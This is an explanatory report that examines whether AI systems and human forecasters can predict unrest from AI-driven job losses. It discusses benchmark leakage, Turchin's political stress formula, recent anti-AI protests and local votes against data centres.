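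So the best AI systems now forecast about as well as skilled humans on short-term questions, but they may add little to what is already known. On ForecastBench's market questions, the systems can see the current market price, which already combines many people's judgements. That price is the equivalent of a no-change forecast and is just as hard to beat. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard would have scored better by copying it. After allowing for the number of comparisons, none of them, including the superforecasters, had demonstrably beaten it.

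### Tests on conflict and protest

ForecastBench takes some of its questions from ACLED, which records protests and riots as well as armed conflict. One standard question is whether a country will have more events of a given type over 30 days than its average over the past year. AI systems had matched superforecasters on the computer-generated questions by May 2026, and many now appear to be ahead.

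However, the institute's announcement combines the ACLED questions with those about share prices, economic data and Wikipedia pages. A system could earn an excellent overall score while being mediocre at forecasting riots. These questions also suit AI systems particularly well, because they reward looking up a lot of data and calculating base rates. To show that the systems can forecast unrest, ForecastBench would need to score the ACLED questions separately and compare the results with those of a simple rule, as the VIEWS challenge did.

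Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which covers American politics, may give more direct evidence. It lists probabilities from political experts, Metaculus users and three AI companies side by side, along with the AI systems' reasons. Readers will be able to compare the groups' accuracy as the outcomes become known.

### Why AI forecasters can't be tested on history

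A language model's training data may include the outcome of a past event it is asked to forecast. This problem, called leakage, is especially serious for famous upheavals. If a model is told to assume that it is November 2010 and rates Tunisia as high risk, nobody can tell whether the rating reflects conditions at the time or the uprising that began the following month. Retrodiction, the usual test in cliodynamics, is therefore close to useless for these systems.

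Leaks can also affect tests on recent events. *AI forecasting in 2026* examines an earlier claim that a system had matched superforecasters. The system scored 0.108 on two past rounds of ForecastBench, against 0.111 for the superforecasters (lower is better). The system's developers found leaked information in 1.65% of search results. Even that small share could matter to such a narrow lead, because a single page that reveals the answer can decide a question. The developers' live test covered only 64 questions, too few to show whether the system was better than the market.

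Live questions avoid the problem, which is why Epoch AI, a research group, considers ForecastBench free of contamination from training data. But AI forecasters have a live record of only about two years. No wave of job losses to AI has happened in that time, so their ability to predict one is untested.

### Questions that forecasters can answer now

Skilled humans and AI systems are most reliable on questions with an answer within about a year, a trusted source to settle them and a base rate to start from. Two questions about AI and society could meet these conditions:

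1. Will the US unemployment rate for December 2027 be 6.0% or higher, as first published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics?
2. Will ACLED list at least 20 protests or riots in France between 1 January and 30 June 2027 whose descriptions mention job losses blamed on AI, counting the entries as they stand on 31 July 2027?

For the first question, forecasters can check a long record of how often unemployment has risen by two points in about a year. The first published figure settles the question, so later revisions don't matter, and nobody has to decide whether AI caused the rise. The second question is only about what protesters blame. The organisers should first count matching events in late 2026 and change the threshold of 20 if the count makes the answer obvious.

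Governments would probably prefer to know whether large job losses would *lead to* riots. That requires a conditional forecast, such as the chance of riots if unemployment passes 8%. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year ago, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Alexander reports that the experts involved expect the systems to improve gradually but still rate them below the top superforecasters.

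Even a good conditional forecast wouldn't show that unemployment caused the riots, because a financial crisis could produce both. To study forecasts of cause and effect, the institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. They can't do that with a country, so to study real job losses they will have to compare places that lost different amounts of work, as Caprettini and Voth did with threshing machines.

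## Current forecasts of unrest caused by AI

Forecasters do best on questions that name an event, a place and a deadline. People who predict unrest from AI rarely supply all three, and their most detailed predictions give no probability. Nobody can score such predictions yet, but readers can check the reasoning behind them and compare it with what had happened by late 2026.

### Turchin's unemployed lawyers

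*When A.I. Comes for the Elites* argues that AI threatens people with advanced degrees, who have the skills and connections to organise against a government. Turchin expects this to be more dangerous than the losses of American men without degrees since the 1970s. In his view, those men lacked leaders and organisation, so they could do little except vote for politicians like Donald Trump. He also makes a comparison with horses, whose number in the United States fell from 21 million to 3 million between 1900 and 1960, partly because of cars and tractors. Society barely noticed, because horses have no power to resist.

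Turchin worries most about young lawyers. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 in 2010. Starting salaries fall into two groups, with about a quarter near $190,000, about half near $60,000 and almost none in between. Many of the lower earners owe $160,000 or more. Turchin cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44% of legal work, and points out that Robespierre, Lenin and Castro were all lawyers. He predicts "a huge destabilizing shock" within "say, a decade". He wrote this early in the ChatGPT period, so the decade should end around the mid-2030s.

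The evidence about lawyers is weaker than it seems. Many revolutionaries were lawyers, but so are many ordinary politicians, and Turchin calls a law degree the surest route to American political office for anyone who isn't super-rich. The number of lawyers per person rose for forty years, and the split in their salaries appeared in the 1990s, yet American unrest stayed low until 2010. The 44% figure is also an estimate of exposure to AI, not a forecast of lost jobs.

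A reader objected that the United States has too few young people for a revolution and no inspiring story about what should come after one. Turchin agreed about age, noting that the share of Americans in the most "dangerous" age group peaked in the late 2010s and is now falling, though he doesn't consider the size of this group the most important cause of instability.

Turchin's more recent writing adds little that could be scored as a forecast. In *Human Unpredictability is Overrated*, Turchin (2026) accepts that nobody can make very accurate long-range predictions about societies. He attributes this to chaos, in which tiny initial differences grow into large ones, and thinks individual people are fairly predictable. In November 2026 he posted *China and AGI* (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people). Its subtitle, "A report on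 my trip to Chongqing", doesn't suggest a dated forecast.

### From lost careers to civil war

In Small Wars Journal's *Could Artificial General Intelligence Adoption Start a Civil War in America?* (2025), Timothy Heath, a defence researcher at RAND, uses Turchin's theory to describe how a revolt might develop:

1. AGI replaces large numbers of lawyers, analysts, programmers and financial workers, and creates too few good new jobs.
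2. The displaced professionals turn against the leaders who backed AGI.
3. They find followers among the many Americans whose living standards have stagnated.
4. The government tries to suppress them, which sets off a civil war or revolution.

Heath gives no date or probability for any of these steps, but he cites Turchin and Goldstone's figure that about 75% of past societies in a similar position suffered some kind of political collapse. Even if that figure were reliable, it would apply only to a country already under severe stress, so it is not the probability that AGI leads to civil war.

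Heath argues that the United States already has too many would-be elites, saying that more than half of American graduates are still underemployed ten years after graduation. But a high rate doesn't show that the surplus is growing, and Mounk pointed out in his criticism of Turchin that underemployment is no more common than it was three decades ago.

Heath also thinks liberal democracies could be especially vulnerable, because they are less willing than autocracies to jail or purge frustrated elites. The Task Force model only partly supports this, because its data showed the highest risk in factional partial democracies, not full ones. But Heath expects rival elites to use public institutions against each other, which could turn a full democracy into a factional partial one.

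### Organised groups for and against AI

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals". The loyalists would be people whose income depends on the AI industry, from company owners to the workers who service its buildings. The radicals would be people who had lost their jobs or their independence to AI and had received neither compensation nor protection. Jedlička thinks the radicals may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation because many will be skilled professionals.

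Jedlička adds two ideas that Turchin and Heath lack. People may react to the expectation of powerful AI, so serious conflict could come before large job losses. And when a company lays people off, the public's belief about the cause matters more than the actual cause. If that is right, executives who credit AI for ordinary cost-cutting are encouraging people to blame AI. A forecast of riots *blamed* on AI could then come true even if AI has no large effect on employment.

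This account's weakness is that it fits almost any outcome. It allows conflict to start before or after AI takes people's jobs, or not at all if governments respond well. Jedlička presents these as possibilities that other writers had neglected, which is fair, but they don't amount to a prediction.

Some warnings are even vaguer. Wilkins (2026) reports in *AI Zillionaires Are Starting to Get Scared* that Mark Cuban and other technology billionaires fear the backlash against AI could turn into a revolution. Their fear may affect how they spend their money, but it is not evidence that a revolution is likely.

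### Could growth, redistribution or slow adoption keep the peace?

The opposing view is that AI will make countries richer, and that governments can share the gains or slow the change. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, explains why growth alone isn't enough. In one experiment, ChatGPT cut the time professionals spent on writing tasks by 40%. In a study of customer-support agents, an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15%. An employer can use such gains to raise pay, shorten hours, expand the business or cut staff. Marciniak argues that the choice depends more on competition, taxes, unions and social protection than on the technology.

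Heath doubts that redistribution will happen, because rich people have usually managed to block it. He cites the historian Walter Scheidel, who found that only wars, plagues, revolutions and state collapse have greatly reduced inequality. Turchin has no confidence in today's American political system. But when a reader asked whether a reformer could still win power lawfully, he pointed to the Progressive Era and the New Deal and asked, "Why not today?" Some of the crises that Hoyer and colleagues studied also ended in reform, such as England's after 1819. History therefore doesn't rule out redistribution, but nobody can say how likely it is.

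On 23 October 2026, China's State Council asked local governments to be careful about how widely and how fast AI spreads in industries that employ many workers, according to *China's AI Jobs Problem* (Farquharson, 2026). Farquharson says so senior a body had not made such a clear request before, although China still strongly favours spreading AI. Because the guidance concerns labour-intensive industries, it may do little for unemployed graduates, the people Turchin considers dangerous. Jedlička thinks the European Union's worker protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control over the economy could soften the shock.

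In *We've Seen This Before… Many Times*, Diamandis (2026) scored American upheavals of the past 250 years. The scores put 2025–26 ninth for civil unrest, and AI and robotics seventh for technological disruption. They are Diamandis's personal judgements, and they compare finished episodes, such as the Civil War, with one that may have only just begun.

The optimists are no more precise than the pessimists:

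| Source | Event | Place | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turchin | "Huge destabilizing shock", with revolution or civil war the usual outcome in the past | Mainly the United States | About a decade | None |
| Small Wars Journal | Civil war or revolution led by displaced professionals | United States and perhaps other democracies | None | None for AI |
| Jedlička | Conflict between organised groups for and against AI | Some countries | None | None |
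| Wilkins | Revolution, as feared by technology billionaires | Not specified | None | None |
| Marciniak | Good or bad outcome, depending on institutions | Not specified | None | None |

The expert panel's forecast of democratic decline by 2040 does have a probability, but it doesn't cover riots or strikes.

### An AI shock in the Political Stress Indicator

Turchin and Heath make a qualitative argument about AI. When we put an AI shock into Turchin's formula for political stress, the results are much less alarming than their argument, and sometimes absurd.

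The Political Stress Indicator, Ψ, multiplies popular anger, competition among elites and the government's financial trouble. AI could lower both w, the worker's wage relative to GDP per person, and λ, the share of the population in work. The formula has no separate term for unemployment, so lost jobs affect Ψ only through average elite income, ε. This depends on λ because the model assumes that elites receive all the income workers don't.

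In this example, total output, the number of elites and everything else stay the same.

| | w | λ | Workers' share of GDP (wλ) | 1/w | ε | Ψ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 0.5 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 | – |
| Pay falls 20%, nobody loses a job | 0.8 | 0.5 | 40% | 1.25 | 0.60 | 2.08 | +4% |
| A fifth of workers lose their jobs, pay holds | 1.0 | 0.4 | 40% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.67 | −17% |
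| Both | 0.8 | 0.4 | 32% | 1.25 | 0.68 | 1.84 | −8% |

In the formula, mass unemployment reduces measured stress by 17%. The formula counts the lost wages as income for elites, which calms them, and does not include the anger of the people who lost their jobs. A professional's job loss affects the result only through the average income of elites.

Turchin might reasonably reply that λ was meant to be nearly constant, at about 0.5, and that mass unemployment would also lower wages and trust. But that means the formula was not built for the kind of shock people fear from AI. Falling trust can't raise Ψ much in any case. According to Heath, American trust in the government has rarely been above 20% since 2008. If 80% of people already distrust the government, further distrust can raise Ψ by at most a quarter.

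Growth also lowers the index, Ψ, even when workers get nothing from it. Suppose AI raises GDP per person by 20% while wages and government debt stay the same. The relative wage falls to 0.83, which raises popular anger by 20%, but the ratio of debt to GDP falls by 17%, and the two changes cancel out. Elites receive the whole gain, so their average income rises from 0.50 to 0.58, which lowers Ψ by 14%.

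Over time, the low relative wage raises Ψ again. In Turchin's equation for elite numbers, this wage level adds about 0.02 to e each year, and after ten years Ψ is 23% above where it started. This assumes that employers' profits keep lifting more people into the elite. If a few AI companies and their shareholders take most of the profits while professional jobs disappear, the number of rich people may not grow. There would instead be more disappointed people, whom the equation leaves out.

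### Who counts as elite?

A hypothetical town shows how much depends on the definition of an elite. Its 90 professionals each earn 4 times GDP per person, and its 10 business owners each earn 14 times. AI halves the professionals' incomes and triples the owners', while the number of graduates looking for a professional job rises from 20 to 60, each earning GDP per person. With the number of government posts fixed, the formula measures elite pressure as the number of elites divided by their average income.

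| Who counts as elite | Number and average income before | Number and average income after | Change in elite pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals and owners | 100 people, 5.0 | 100 people, 6.0 | −17% |
| Anyone earning at least 3 times GDP per person | 100 people, 5.0 | 10 people, 42.0 | −99% |
| Professionals only | 90 people, 4.0 | 90 people, 2.0 | +100% |
| Professionals, owners and graduates seeking professional jobs | 120 people, 4.3 | 160 people, 4.1 | +40% |

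The same events can double the pressure or remove nearly all of it, depending on how elites are defined. Under the strict income definition, a ruined professional no longer counts as elite and drops out of the calculation. Turchin defines elite overproduction to include people who *seek* elite positions, so the last row is closest to his theory. But his formula uses the average income of existing elites, which is closer to the first row. Using the median instead would turn the first row's 17% fall into a doubling, because the median member of that group is a professional.

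Forecasters can't use the PSI to predict whether AI will raise or lower political stress until they define who counts as elite. They would have to publish that definition in advance, because afterwards it would be easy to pick one that matched events.

### Is AI outside past experience?

A better formula would still need relevant data, and AI could differ from earlier shocks in several ways, including speed. Even the horses in Turchin's example disappeared over sixty years, at about 3% a year. No rich country has ever lost a large share of its professional jobs within five years, so there is no data on such a loss.

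Education is another difference. The studies of threshing machines cover farm labourers, and those of industrial robots cover mostly less educated factory workers. Turchin argues that a surplus of young people with advanced degrees was the main force behind the revolutions of 1848 and the Arab uprisings of 2011. Those are useful precedents for graduates who can't start a career, but less useful for people who lose an established one, such as a 45-year-old accountant with a mortgage.

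AI could also reach many countries at once. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) includes "global scalability" among the reasons AI could differ from earlier automation. If every rich country adopts the same AI systems in the same few years, researchers will have few unaffected places to compare them with, and riots in thirty countries would provide little more evidence of AI's effects than riots in one.

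The largest difference may be how much governments need their people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states and economies have served human interests largely because they could not function without human participation. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. *The Intelligence Curse* similarly argues that powerful people who no longer need workers have less reason to invest in them. A general strike would also achieve little if machines did most of the work.

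Policing could change in the same way. Turchin compared mass protests in Ukraine, Russia and Belarus and found that their outcomes depended heavily on whether the army and senior officials stayed loyal. Governments that used AI for surveillance and policing would depend less on that loyalty. AI could also help governments persuade people to stay at home or help organisers persuade them to protest, and there is no good evidence yet about which effect would be larger.

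If these changes make protest hopeless, AI could both harm people greatly and reduce unrest. Carvalho explores an unlikely but severe outcome in which AGI concentrates the world economy in a few hands and breaks democratic institutions. A forecast of riots would then be wrong, but the lack of unrest would not mean that people were doing well.

Jedlička replies that the politics may be familiar even if the technology is new. He argues that writers such as Kulveit treat people as onlookers, although disruptive technologies have repeatedly provoked organised resistance, as in the Luddite and Swing risings. Whichever technology replaces them, workers resist only if they have someone to blame, some hope that protest will help, and a belief that others will join them.

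The reply is convincing for the next few years, while people still staff the police and army and pay most of the taxes, but it gets weaker as AI takes over more of those roles. It also helps with only some questions. Past unrest suggests that people are more likely to revolt where they have no other work nearby, but forecasters could never use the old mechanisms to predict when a revolt would start.

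### What the protests have been about

By late 2026 there had been many protests against AI, most of them small. Few were mainly about jobs.

Safety has been the most common theme. In July, *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) described a march from OpenAI's offices in San Francisco to Anthropic's. The marchers wanted every major AI company to promise to pause development if all the others credibly did the same. In September, about two dozen people joined another "Stop the AI Race" protest, outside a technology conference in the city, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026). The nationwide October protest covered in KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) called for a freeze on rapid AI development and for new laws.

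The largest of these protests with a published attendance figure drew about 1,000 people on 21 November, when the campaign group PauseAI demanded a moratorium on advanced AI. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026), the source of that figure, also reports that hundreds marched through London on 5 December to demand AI regulation and oppose new data centres on environmental grounds.

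People have also protested against AI for reasons other than job losses. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reports three protests from early 2026. A march past the London offices of DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta drew up to 500 people, by the organisers' count. In Virginia, 200 people marched on the state capital against data centres. About three dozen gathered at OpenAI's headquarters amid anger over the possible use of its technology for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Job losses were only a minor theme of one protest described in *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*.

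These numbers are tiny compared with the millions who marched in Brazil in 2013. The archive that Turchin and Korotayev used to assess the 2010 forecast would exclude the two smallest San Francisco protests because each had fewer than 100 people. It might also exclude the march past the London offices, which targeted companies rather than a government. The much larger French youth protests of October 2026 would count, but according to Hayat, the students were mainly protesting how the authorities treated them.

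Anger about work shows up more clearly in strikes. Jedlička cites the American screenwriters who demanded rules on the use of AI in 2023, and automation was a main issue in the dockworkers' strike of October 2024. Both groups had unions and a contract to negotiate. Most office workers have neither, so they may find it harder to strike than Jedlička's argument about skilled professionals suggests.

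Violence is harder to assess. Kleinfeld's study of American political violence lists AI among the grievances of recent attackers, but they acted alone, whereas Jedlička imagines an organised movement. Jedlička also mentions opponents of AI who have gone on hunger strike or tried to sabotage models by "poisoning" their training data with bad material. Turchin's database of political violence would miss both, as well as any threat or non-fatal arson attack against an AI company.

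### Votes against data centres

The strongest public action against the AI industry so far has been voting against data centres. CNBC counted 41 local measures about data centres on ballots in 10 US states on 3 November 2026, and voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026), the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

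The worry about bills has some basis. Marciniak cites a study for Virginia's legislature which found that data centres were paying the full cost of their electricity service. But the new power plants and lines needed to meet future demand, together with higher energy prices, could cost a typical Dominion Energy household another $14 to $37 a month. In parts of west London, where data centres had helped use up grid capacity, some housing developers learned they might wait until 2037 for a connection.

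People could have these complaints even if nobody lost a job to AI, and governments could deal with many of them by changing who pays for power lines. A resident who uses AI at work every day may still vote against a data centre because of the electricity bill, so such votes are poor evidence for Turchin's theory.

Opposition to data centres is also one of the few subjects here with a dated forecast. The State of AI Report (2026) graded its own 2025 prediction about this opposition as "Partial". Of its ten predictions for the year, it counted two as hits, five as partly right and three as misses. That record is hard to judge because half of the predictions were only partly right and the forecasters graded themselves.

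### Why hostile opinion is not unrest

Polls show far more hostility to AI than the protests do. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Neither result measures anger about jobs. A Glassdoor report cited in Merchant's *The real AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) found that workers are increasingly negative about AI, which comes closer. Merchant thinks AI has so far mostly made workers miserable instead of replacing them by the tens of millions.

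If 64% of adults think AI is moving too fast, that is roughly 170 million Americans, yet the anti-AI protests drew about 1,000 people at most. Kuran's work on revolutions suggests this is partly because people who share a complaint wait for others to act first. Many may also not care enough to march. Pollsters can't separate these explanations by asking only for opinions, but they could ask whether people would join a protest and how many others would have to be there.

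Voting on data centres may have given some opponents a substitute for protest, as elections may have done for workers who lost out to robots. The data centre votes may equally have brought opponents together and made later protests easier to organise. Researchers could test these possibilities by comparing towns that held a vote with similar towns where residents had no say.
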